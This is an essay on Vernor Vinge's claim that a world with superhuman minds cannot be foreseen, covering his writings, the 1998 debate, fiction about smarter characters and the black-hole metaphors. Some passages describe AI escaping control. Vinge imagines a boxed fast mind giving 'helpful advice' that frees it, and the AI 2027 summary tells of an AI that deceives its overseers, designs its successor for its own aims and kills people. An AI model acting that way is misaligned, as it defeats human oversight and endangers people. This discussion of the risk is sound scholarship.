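# Vinge's claim that a world with superhuman intelligence cannot be foreseen, and its critics

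## What Vinge claimed, from 1983 to 1998

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. From the early 1980s he argued that people would soon create minds far more intelligent than any human, and that nobody living before that event could foresee the world after it. He called the event the Singularity and saw it as the point where our models of the future stop working. Other writers have since used the word differently, for a general acceleration of technology or for a growth curve that rises to infinity, which Vinge's Singularity does not require.

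The idea has an intuitive basis. Any forecast of the year 2100 rests on the rarely stated assumption that the people making decisions will have roughly human goals and intelligence. If something much cleverer makes the decisions, that assumption no longer holds, and it isn't obvious what should replace it. Several of Vinge's critics accepted that this would make the future harder to foresee but disputed that it would make it impossible to foresee. Researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) later kept a narrower version of the claim.

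Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry, he retired to write full-time. His claim has had much influence, but his non-fiction on it up to 1998 was limited to a magazine column, some remarks in a story collection, one conference paper, interviews, and a set of replies to critics. The wording varied among them, which matters because some of the later objections apply to one wording but not another.

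### The early wordings

The column came out in January 1983 in *Omni*, a magazine of popular science and science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the key passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". After it, he wrote, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding." He believed the singularity already haunted a number of science-fiction authors, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible.

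Vinge returned to the subject in an afterword in his 1987 story collection, *True Names and Other Dangers*. He was explaining why he had never written a sequel about the first human with an amplified mind, which an editor had told him nobody could write. He described the singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and again claimed that the world would pass beyond our understanding. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, reproduces the passage.

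Vinge put both descriptions into one sentence and did not choose between them, but they are not equivalent. If new models must be applied, then perhaps somebody can find them, and the problem is the old habit of extrapolating trends. If the world passes beyond our understanding, no model that a human could understand will work.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge (1993) made the full argument ten years after the column, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented that March at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version in its Winter 1993 issue. In the abstract, he predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

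Vinge first described four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers could "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent. A large network could do so together with its users. The interface between person and machine could become so intimate that the user counted as superhuman. Or biologists could improve the human intellect directly. Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence that one of them would work. But they are less independent than that suggests, because by his own account the first three depend largely on better hardware, and a stall in hardware would delay all three.

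Vinge also based his dates largely on hardware. Computers had improved steadily for decades, and he concluded that the event would happen within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He did not think that fast machines would be enough. He thought writing the software would probably be tricky and involve many false starts, so he expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain.

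Vinge then argued that progress would accelerate. Minds better than ours would make progress faster, and could create still better minds in even less time. The best analogy he saw was with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests variants by whether they live or die. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads and reject bad ideas without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring about a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would likely arrive within the next century.

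Vinge concluded that the Singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". (Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*, a lightly revised text of the same essay, has "our old models", which leaves a little more room for new ones.) As evidence he cited the writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. He said these writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations reached the unknowable only a short way into the future, and even stories about travel between the planets seemed to belong beyond that wall.

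Little of this is a derivation of Vinge's claim. The four routes and the acceleration are arguments that something big will happen quickly, but they do not by themselves show that nobody can say what. The novelists' testimony shows that a demanding kind of imagining had become hard for them, which is a weaker claim. Vinge was open about the gap. When he asked what would happen a month or two after the event, or a day or two, he answered, "I have only analogies to point to".

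The main analogy also has a weakness. Human thought is a different process from natural selection, but the machines, as he described them there, run the same process as human thought, only faster. A reader could accept all of this and still expect a human sort of future that arrives early.

Vinge allowed that the event might never come. He cited Roger Penrose and John Searle, who had argued against thinking machines on principle, and an August 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about the raw power of the brain. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might be ten orders of magnitude short. If they were right, Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s,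 because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. The result would look like a golden age but also be an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

Vinge described in some detail a future without superhuman minds, which is quite foreseeable. He thought the future could not be foreseen only if such minds appear. He did not think anyone could halt progress toward them, since every advance in automation brings a military, economic or even artistic advantage, and a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

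### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge made his argument more precise with a distinction he introduced briefly during a dispute about safety. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and use their results without danger. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to the outside, under masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would do a year's thinking in about half a minute of the masters' time. Over some years of its own time, it would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free.

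Vinge called this fast-thinking prisoner weakly superhuman, meaning that it has a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He illustrated the difference with a dog whose thinking is enormously sped up. He doubted that even a thousand years of life as a dog, lived this way, would add up to any human insight. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

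The dog example shows that a mind can become faster without becoming a different kind of mind, but it doesn't show that any kind of mind stands above ours as ours stands above a dog's. Vinge thought such a mind was likely, and his critics would attack this assumption.

Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence had the weak sort in mind, while the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong sort. His own treatment of the two suggests why. We know from the inside what a human mind is like, even if it is sped up, and Vinge predicted that a sped-up one would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. (At a million to one, three weeks comes to about 57,000 years of thinking.) Later in the essay he remarked that any mind that stays at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape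 loop than a person. Weak superhumanity is therefore fast and dangerous but not especially hard to understand, so if the future really cannot be foreseen, the strong form must be the reason.

Communication is central to Vinge's picture of the strong form. Strongly superhuman entities would probably exchange thoughts at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of one ego could then be copied and merged with another, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Vinge thought that our notions of good and evil presuppose "isolated, immutable minds", and that the new era would be too different to fit them, however cleverly and benignly people brought it about. This is a more interesting reason than speed alone to think the future unforeseeable, because it does away with separate people, and nearly all our thinking about the future assumes them. But it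 is also a fairly specific description of a future that he had said could not be foreseen.

### What he owed to von Neumann and Good

Vinge did not claim to have originated the word "singularity" or the idea of the runaway. He traced the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam described one of their conversations in a 1958 tribute. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge noted that von Neumann still appeared to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge himself thought superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thus gave von Neumann's remark a definite cause. He also changed its subject a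 little, to what people can foresee. Ulam's sentence is about human affairs ceasing to go on as before, and people might in principle foresee that in every detail.

The mechanism comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

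Vinge thought that Good had described the runaway accurately but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Good's proviso that the machine be docile had helped with prediction as well as safety, because whoever holds a tool has at least some idea of what it will be used for. Without that proviso, people lose the simplest reason to expect a future they chose.

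### The exchange of 1998

Vinge worded his claim most boldly in a mid-1990s interview with Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, after the essay but before the debate over it. In the interview, which Elon University has excerpted, he described his vision as very narrow and said he called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." Read literally, this is strong unknowability, the claim that humans can know nothing useful about a world that superhuman minds have shaped.

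Robin Hanson, an economist who was then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, wanted somebody to test Vinge's claim. In a mailing-list message headed *Singularity*, he complained that conversations on the subject turned into enumerations of possibilities, so no single view received enough criticism. He decided to focus the discussion on Vinge, the person most associated with the word. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, recounted that he invited 34 people to comment, thirteen did so, and Vinge answered them one by one. Two weeks of open debate followed in September on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to extend human life and abilities through technology. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, had limited each comment to 1,500 words, so the contributions are short and some are little more than sketches.

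Hanson, an economist with a long-standing interest in growth, wrote one of the thirteen commentaries himself. Of the others, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, said the most about unknowability. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, questioned how suddenly change would come. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, looked at how technology spreads between rich and poor groups. Three commentators were science fiction writers like Vinge. Gregory Benford and David Brin were also trained in physics, and the Australian Damien Broderick had just published a book on the Singularity, which he called "the Spike".

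Alexander Chislenko wrote on artificial intelligence and the economics of future societies. Damien Sullivan, a regular on the list, doubted that any mind could have thoughts that were in principle inaccessible to humans. Peter McCluskey mainly wanted a better name for the event, and Mitchell Porter proposed sorting all the scenarios by their assumptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then eighteen and later a founder of alignment research, welcomed the Singularity as good and very nearly inevitable. Vinge admitted to "great emotional resonance" with this view and distrusted it for that reason. *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted the debate as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), keeping eight of the comments and leaving out those of Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky.

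Hanson also invited Good, Stent, Drexler, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler to comment. Vinge had cited all seven in 1993, but none of them did. Most of the critics who commented were already comfortable with the idea of superhuman machines, which shaped the debate. Vinge noted in his replies that the objection he had met most often before was that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one, whereas this group mostly attacked the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. The exchange is therefore an unusually good test of whether people could foresee anything past the Singularity, though a poor test of whether it will happen.

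It also led Vinge to reword his claim. In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second point is weak unknowability, which is much milder than "completely unknowable", although Vinge's intuition still favoured the stronger version.

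## Why an author cannot write a smarter character

Vinge's claim about the future began as a practical difficulty with a short story. In 1962, as a high-school senior, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalled reasoning that memory is only the retrieval of information, so hardware ought to be able to extend human reason too. The plot included trials on chimpanzees before the one on the human hero. When he described it all to his younger sister, she told him it sounded pretty dull except for the part about the chimpanzee.

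So Vinge wrote the chimpanzee story first and planned to write the important one, with the human hero, once he was famous. John W. Campbell, editor of the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!" It appeared in the March 1966 issue, according to Vinge's *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (1993).

By Vinge's own account, he never wrote the sequel that Campbell is often said to have rejected. He once tried "something similar", and Campbell's letter of rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge quoted only this opening, so his account leaves out any reasons Campbell gave. The moral Vinge drew was "Keep your supermen offstage", or else write about them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell had done in a story of his own. Vinge added an option that Campbell never mentioned,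 writing about the superman when he is senile, as an episode of the television comedy *Quark* had done.

### The chimpanzee's mind

The hero of "Bookworm, Run!" is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whose brain works with a powerful remote computer. The researchers had connected the computer to the US government's central data store to program it, and the link stayed open by accident. Norman takes in everything the government holds, including its secrets, about 10^15 bits in all. Within six hours he escapes from the most secure post in the country, eludes a large armed force and detects a Soviet spy network the authorities had missed. The soldiers catch him largely because he goes out of range of his computer and his mind breaks down.

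Vinge conveys this mind mostly by giving it facts. Scraps of aircraft manuals and intelligence reports keep breaking into Norman's thoughts, often so many that he can't use them. The NESS (2021), a site run by a society of sceptics, argues that a writer can easily make a character knowledgeable by having it state facts, but that it is much harder to make one wise or able to think in complex and logical ways, and harder still if the character is to be smarter than the writer.

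Norman's one real feat of reasoning is his deduction about the spies. Vinge gives a few grounds for it, mainly that the new Soviet leaders are too clever to be doing as badly as they seem to be. Otherwise Norman knows it "without any specific reason", so the reader gets the conclusion but few of the steps. Norman also has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, so Vinge had already written his superman as a child.

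Near the end, Pederson, the general in charge of the post, wants to stop anyone from trying the device on a human because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we." Yet he predicts that, with more time, Norman would probably have deduced the range limit and found an escape that really worked, though he has no idea what that escape would have been. Even in this first version of Vinge's idea, then, a person who cannot work out a smarter mind's plan can still say something about how it will turn out.

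### The argument, premise by premise

The rule that people call Vinge's Law is Yudkowsky's rewording of the lesson. In Arbital's *Vinge's Law* it reads, "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." The reason offered is that to really know how such a character would think, the author would have to be that smart too. (Alignment researchers later derived a non-fiction version about predicting a stronger player's moves, which Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* keeps separate from the rule about characters.) Spelled out, the argument runs:

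1. To write what a character thinks of, the author must think of it.
2. A significantly smarter character thinks of things that the author cannot think of.
3. So there are thoughts of that character which the author cannot write.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion covers only some of the character's thoughts, since a genius also thinks about ordinary things like lunch and the weather. Campbell's verdict that nobody could write the story follows only if the story depends on the thoughts an author can't come up with. A story about the first amplified human probably would depend on them, since they make him worth writing about, but a chase story with a chimpanzee could do without them.

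Taken literally, the premise that an author must think of her character's ideas herself is false, because she can borrow them. A novelist who plays chess badly can give her heroine a brilliant game by copying the moves from a chess program, and a novelist with an ordinary grasp of physics can let a character in 1850 discover relativity. She can also consult people cleverer than herself. Vinge knew how much such help could add. He guessed in his 1993 essay that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. A more accurate premise is that the ideas must be available to the author from somewhere, so the limit depends on everything she can draw on rather than on her talent alone. But human advisers and existing machines can supply only ideas that they already have or can find, so they help much less with a character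 who is smarter than everybody than with one who is only smarter than the author.

An author can also take more time than her character. Larry Niven, a science-fiction writer, observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, though he still found superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write. Arbital takes this to mean that speed is easier to depict than a better kind of mind. An author who works eight hours a day for six months on what her character decides in one minute has about 86,000 times as long to think. But at the million-to-one speed of Vinge's imagined prisoner, the character gets nearly two years of thinking in one minute of outside time, which is more than the author had. She can still keep her advantage by choosing short scenes and slower machines.

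Extra time may not help an author at all if the character is superhuman in the strong sense. Like Vinge's sped-up dog, which might never reach a human insight, the author might think for six months without reaching a single superhuman one.

An author also controls the world in which her character succeeds. Yudkowsky lists three ways to exploit this, according to Arbital. The author can plant the resources for a solution in earlier chapters, while the character has to improvise. She can choose only puzzles that the character can solve, while the character seems to handle whatever comes along. She can also make an idea work when it merely sounds good, though such ideas work less reliably in real life. Detective fiction relies heavily on the first two, since the author knows who did it before the detective does. The NESS makes the fair point that this is the easy part of writing Sherlock Holmes,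 and that the impressive part is how Holmes works through a case. Yudkowsky thinks all three tricks let an author get out somewhat more intelligence than she puts in, but "You cannot get something for nothing." Each trick still starts from a solution that the author could think of.

People can often recognise a good idea that they could not have found, much as anyone can check that a combination opens a lock. This weakens the premise that a smarter character's thoughts are beyond the author. If she can follow an idea once she sees it, she might get it from a colleague, a library or a lucky guess. She would fail to recognise only ideas that she could not grasp even with a patient explanation. Vinge believed that strongly superhuman minds would have such ideas. He wrote in the same afterword that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television but a dog never could. The argument about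 authors assumes that he was right about superhuman minds.

The remaining method is to show the results and leave out the reasoning, as Vinge did with Norman's hunch. This works for both weak and strong superhumanity, because an author can write that the fleet was gone by morning without knowing how anyone could have removed it. But she does not portray the character's mind, and she can choose only results that are not too strange for her to imagine.

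The argument therefore rules out a faithful step-by-step account of how a strongly superhuman character thinks, but not a convincing fake, since most readers know no more about such minds than the author does. A convincing fake may be good enough for a novel, but it is a hazard in a forecast, because a vivid account of what superhuman minds will do can satisfy every reader and still be wrong throughout.

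The argument also doesn't show that people can know nothing about such a mind or its effects. A novelist needs the character's particular thoughts in a particular order, but someone who only wants to know whether superhuman minds would use a great deal of energy needs far less. Vinge tended to treat the two problems as one. When an interviewer for Prometheus (1999), a libertarian science-fiction journal, described the Singularity as the state in which we can't tell meaningful stories about people any more, Vinge answered "Right" and added that the crux was the existence of something a good deal smarter than we are, which "gives you the unknowability." The argument does show that stories are hard to tell, at least from inside such a mind, but it would take a further argument to show that the mind and its effects are unknowable.

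### How Vinge wrote around the limit

Vinge thought writers could at best "creep up on the Singularity, and hang ten at its edge", as surfers do with their toes over the front of the board. He found ways to do this in much of his later fiction. In "The Peddler's Apprentice", which he wrote with Joan D. Vinge, an authority holds technology back, and the reader sees the Singularity through the eyes of a primitive. "Fast Times at Fairmont High" is set before the Singularity, among schoolchildren whose technology is only a little ahead of ours. According to The Alexandrian, a review site, his varied answers to the problem came to define his career.

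In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters miss the event that empties the Earth of people because they are inside "bobbles", spheres in which time stands still. Some believe that an enemy killed the human race and others that it turned into something greater, and Vinge never settles which. The main story, set some fifty million years later among a few hundred survivors, is a murder mystery with a human detective and a human crime. Vinge extrapolates boldly up to the disappearance, giving the travellers who left last so much automation that one person amounts to a whole economy. He gives the reader evidence about what happened next, but no character who saw it.

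For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), Vinge changed the laws of nature instead. His galaxy is divided into zones that determine how far a mind or machine can develop. At the core are the Unthinking Depths, where human thought fails. Around them is the Slow Zone, which contains Earth and permits human-level intelligence but not much more. Further out, in the Beyond, ships can travel faster than light and some fairly sophisticated AI is possible. Outside that is the Transcend, where the Singularity can happen and almost inevitably does. The Alexandrian points out that many authors simply decide that inconvenient technologies don't work, whereas Vinge made the restriction part of his universe and varied it from place to place.

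*A Deepness in the Sky* takes place entirely in the Slow Zone. Vinge told *Prometheus* that nobody can make a superhuman mind there, and that one that wandered in would have to die, suspend operations or become dumber. The characters don't know about this limit, only that certain old hopes, including real artificial intelligence, never came true. They call these the "failed dreams". Vinge said that if the Singularity doesn't happen, people might look back on our own technological hopes the same way in about seventy years. The zones thus gave him a reason to write about a human far future, which he expected only if progress stalled.

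The superhuman minds of the Transcend do affect the story of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, mostly through what they do to others. The worst of them is the Blight, which human researchers set loose without knowing what they were doing, and which, according to the SF Encyclopedia, destroys every sentient culture in its path. Consistent with Norman's hunch, a reader learns roughly what the Blight is after and exactly what harm it does, but sees little of how it thinks.

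Vinge used a related device for minds that are strange rather than superior. The alien Spiders in *A Deepness in the Sky* seem oddly familiar, and the reader eventually learns that a human character wrote all the chapters about them. A human interpreter can excuse any distortion in how the aliens are portrayed, but the interpreter must first understand them, so the device would help little with a mind that no human could follow.

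None of these books is independent evidence for the limit, since Vinge built them around a limit he already believed in. The Australian novelist Greg Egan has written as though it did not exist. His *Diaspora* (1997) opens with the birth of a software mind, narrated stage by stage from within. Egan has argued in an interview that any being capable of abstract reasoning has already crossed the threshold that matters. He compared minds with computers, saying that his old home machine could in principle run anything his new one could, given enough patience and disks. Other minds might be faster or hold more facts, but he suspected that they would use the same general-purpose tools. If he is right, every smarter character is only weakly superhuman, and the author lacks only time and memory. His own practice fits Vinge's Law rather well, though, since he invented and worked through the exotic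 physics that his characters discover.

### A forecast in the form of a story

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, runs into the same difficulty in non-fiction. It describes, month by month, how a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems that become far better than people at AI research. Kokotajlo and his co-authors conceded that their task was impossible. They compared it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, except that superhuman AI would depart even further from past cases. They still thought it worth trying, for the same reason that armed forces play out wars that have not happened.

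AI 2027 relied largely on methods open to a novelist. Its authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and began again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than a hundred people. Where the machines become more capable than the authors, the scenario mostly gives quantities. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 are working at about fifty times human speed, so that each week amounts to a year inside the project. Readers learn how fast the research goes but very little about what the later discoveries are. The breakthroughs it does explain, such as letting a model reason in its own internal signals instead of in words, come from ideas that human researchers had already published.

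People had also thought of the machines' schemes before. Agent-4 tries to design its successor to serve its own aims, and in one of the two endings an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Even if the dates are accurate, these passages cannot show what a mind much better than the authors' would actually plan. At most they set a minimum, since a smarter system would have at least these options and presumably others. The authors were better equipped to write the point where the story divides. There, a small committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using a system that its own researchers suspect of deceiving them, and the committee's members are no smarter than the authors.

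## Wall, event horizon and singularity: what the metaphors say

Vinge compared the limit on foresight to the centre of a black hole in 1983 and to an opaque wall in 1993. Later writers have often preferred the event horizon of a black hole, sometimes treating it as the same thing as the centre. But these images imply different reasons for our ignorance. A wall hides things that we could understand if we could see them. An event horizon hides things because no signal gets out. At the singularity in the centre, the theory we would use to describe it fails.

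### The mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a function has a singularity at a point where it stops being well behaved, typically because its values grow without limit nearby. An example is 1/(t₀ − t), where t is the date in years and t₀ is the start of 2050. Ten years before t₀ the value is 0.1, one year before it is 1, and one day before it is 365. The value doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it passes every finite number before 2050. At t₀ the function is undefined because the denominator is zero. An exponential curve, such as a quantity that doubles every two years, has no singularity because its value is finite on every date, even though it grows without limit over time.

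The function 1/(t₀ − t) is knowable on both sides of its singularity, since anyone can calculate its value for any date before 2050 or after it, when the values are negative. The singularity causes trouble only when somebody uses the function to model a real quantity, which presumably will not become infinite. Benford, a physicist among the 1998 commentators, remarked that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. The function describes a quantity x that grows at the rate x². If a little resistance cuts that rate to x² − 0.001x³, x grows almost as fast at first but levels off at 1,000.

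In aerodynamics, for example, an early formula for the pressure on a wing multiplies the low-speed value by 1/√(1 − M²), where M is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. At M = 1 the formula gives infinite pressure. In reality, shock waves form, the simple formula no longer applies, and engineers need a harder theory. Pilots have flown through the "sound barrier" since 1947.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has singularities too. When a massive star collapses into a black hole, the equations give infinite density and infinitely curved space and time at the centre. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there. They expect a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics to describe the centre better, but nobody has a complete one yet.

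The event horizon is a surface around the centre of a black hole, and nothing inside it can get out, including light. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, it would lie about three kilometres from the centre. General relativity still works at the horizon. A traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special as she crossed it, but she could never come back or send a message out, so people outside could not know what happened to her next. At the centre, the known theory breaks down, so she could not use it to predict what would happen there.

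### What Vinge meant by the word

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He reasoned on the panel that the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable". A few months later, his *Omni* column used the image of a black hole's centre, which is the singularity rather than the horizon. However, he called it "impenetrable", a word that better suits a wall or a horizon.

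Vinge explained the metaphor properly only in his replies of 1998. He wrote that he had taken the word "singularity" from general relativity, where it had no doubt come from mathematics, for the idea of "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. When McCluskey complained about the name, Vinge agreed that its greatest weakness was probably that it suggested infinity, which he had not intended. He liked McCluskey's alternative, "the transcendence", apart from its religious associations.

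This explanation is more modest than his images. The wing formula failed at the speed of sound and engineers found a better one, so the failure of a simple model doesn't show that people can know nothing. Growth models can fail in the same way. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, pointed out that a model which runs to infinity on some date may still fit present growth accurately, and that the infinity then shows where the model stops applying. To conclude that nobody can foresee the future, Vinge also needed the premise that the better model is too hard for human minds. He stated it in a passage that Brand (1999) quoted in *The Singularity*, saying that the new models "are beyond our intelligence". The whole dispute is about that premise, and the comparison with physics doesn't support it.

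Stewart Brand, a writer on technology and the long-term future, distinguished a black hole's singularity from its event horizon when he described the physics, but when he discussed society, he wrote that people treat whatever lies beyond the imagined event horizon as unknowable. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that it is difficult to see past "the event horizon of the historical Singularity". Yudkowsky (2007) named Vinge's whole thesis "Event Horizon" and called it the original meaning of the term. The name has stuck fairly well, although Vinge had argued against "horizon" nine years earlier.

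### A horizon that moves with the observer

That argument began on the Extropians mailing list, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve it in a selection of fifteen posts. Michael Lorrey proposed that the singularity is only the horizon of a person's own vision of the future. He argued that people will amplify their intelligence as they approach it, and so see further, but will always think of themselves as ordinary humans with something incomprehensible still ahead, so the singularity "will NEVER be reached". He thought some people alive in 1998 would already find the civilisation of the internet superhumanly incomprehensible.

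Chislenko had reached a similar view in his commentary. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that keeps moving away. He noted that every prediction is an observer's estimate of a chosen quantity. Most people have no useful model of how technology and society develop together, so he concluded that they had already reached the point of unpredictability.

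Lorrey and Chislenko were describing something more like the horizon at sea than the horizon of a black hole. A sailor whose eyes are two metres above the water sees about five kilometres, and from a mast a hundred metres high, about thirty-six. The line moves as she moves, and nothing happens to a ship that crosses it. A black hole's event horizon is a definite surface in space and time, the same one for everybody, and crossing it is irreversible. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post about Kurzweil's singularity, combines the two ideas. It recommends the black hole's horizon because, to someone falling in, that horizon always appears to be further down. This is roughly what she would see, but she does cross the horizon, at a definite moment by her own watch.

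The sea horizon metaphor also applies only to people who amplify their minds, because Lorrey assumed that observers would grow cleverer as the event approached. He accepted that groups at different levels of intelligence would become incomprehensible to one another. For an unamplified person, this is Vinge's claim without a single date on which it comes true. Lorrey's example is weak evidence for that claim. Someone who has never seen a computer lacks experience and can still learn to use the internet, whereas Vinge was talking about a lack of capacity.

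Vinge answered on 19 September. He conceded that a person who becomes greater than human would more properly regard the event as a horizon, but he wanted to keep "singularity", partly because he thought the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee (or a goldfish) and a human. "Horizon" sounded to him like the technological horizons of the past, which the human mind had been flexible enough to accommodate. This supports choosing "singularity" only if he was right about the size of the change, and Lorrey argued that flexibility would grow along with it.

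Vinge's other reason was that a horizon implies a traveller who is the same person on both sides, and he doubted that anyone would be. He compared the change with the growth of a fertilised egg into a child. It seems odd to describe that growth as an embryo moving toward its horizon, even though the child contains everything the embryo was and could be called an enhanced embryo. He also had in mind the distributed computer systems of the time, whose processes constantly start, merge and vanish. If some of those processes were as capable as people, he expected "weird things" to happen to the notion of a self. He granted "horizon" one advantage, that it implies change will continue.

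Vinge had already used the egg comparison with Kevin Kelly, in the interview also available as Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010). He said that someone a million times greater than you would resemble you about as much as you resemble the egg you came from, and that this was beginning to sound like death again. Kelly replied that it sounded like birth, and asked whether an egg dies to become a person. Vinge then compared a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye, which still makes the water quite blue when poured into a bathtub. But after a few million years, he said, the time comes to expand again.

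The argument from identity is the better of his two reasons because it explains why becoming superhuman might not let *you* see past the limit, but it has less to do with prediction. An embryo can't foresee the child because it can't foresee anything. An embryologist can foresee a good deal about the child, including its organs and roughly its date of birth, whether or not the child is the same person as the embryo.

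### Where the event horizon misleads

A black hole's horizon has an exact position, whereas foresight usually fades gradually. Astronomers can give the date of a solar eclipse in 2200, but meteorologists can't tell you whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month. How far ahead people can predict depends on the question, and Hanson accordingly saw only "a fog of possibilities" where Vinge saw a wall. A defender of Vinge could answer that every forecast that assumes human decision-makers would fail at once on the day superhuman minds took over the decisions. This boundary would be fairly sharp if the takeover lasted a week and very blurred if it lasted fifty years, so even its sharpness depends on a separate claim about speed.

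The event horizon comparison is also misleading because it attributes the difficulty to missing signals. An event horizon blocks signals to every outside observer, however intelligent. No signals reach us from next week either, yet people predict much of it well because they have theories that they expect to hold until then. A future with superhuman minds must therefore differ in some other way. If it is unusually hard to foresee, the reason must be that our theories of how people behave stop applying, or that we could not grasp better ones. Once such minds existed, any remaining humans might be able to watch and even question them, and still fail to understand the answers. Vinge's original comparison with the singularity is more accurate here because it concerns the failure of a theory.

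Kurzweil accepted the event horizon metaphor but argued that the horizon blocks less than people suppose. He asked how we, whose brains he put at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second, could imagine what a civilisation with 10⁶⁰ would think and do in 2099. He answered that physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one, so conceptual thinking can also give us "meaningful insights" into life after the Singularity. He also reported the view that the radiation black holes give off carries coded information about their contents.

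Physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole because they have tested general relativity outside black holes and have no reason to think it stops working at the horizon, where nothing special happens locally. They are much less willing to apply it at the centre. Kurzweil's reply is therefore a good answer to people who say that a horizon makes knowledge impossible, but it does not address Vinge's 1983 image of the centre. It would work against Vinge only if we had a theory, tested on the human world, that we could trust to hold for superhuman minds. Physics and economics offer candidates, but Kurzweil's analogy does not show that any of them qualifies. The radiation from a black hole also has no counterpart, since nothing reaches us from 2099.

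Kurzweil also used the word "singularity" differently, to suggest unimaginably large values. He agreed with Vinge that nothing becomes infinite, and put the universe's capacity for intelligence at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. But nobody can picture even 10⁶⁰ calculations per second, and Kurzweil predicted that figure and gave a date for it, so something can be unimaginable and still be predictable.

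### Three claims that share one word

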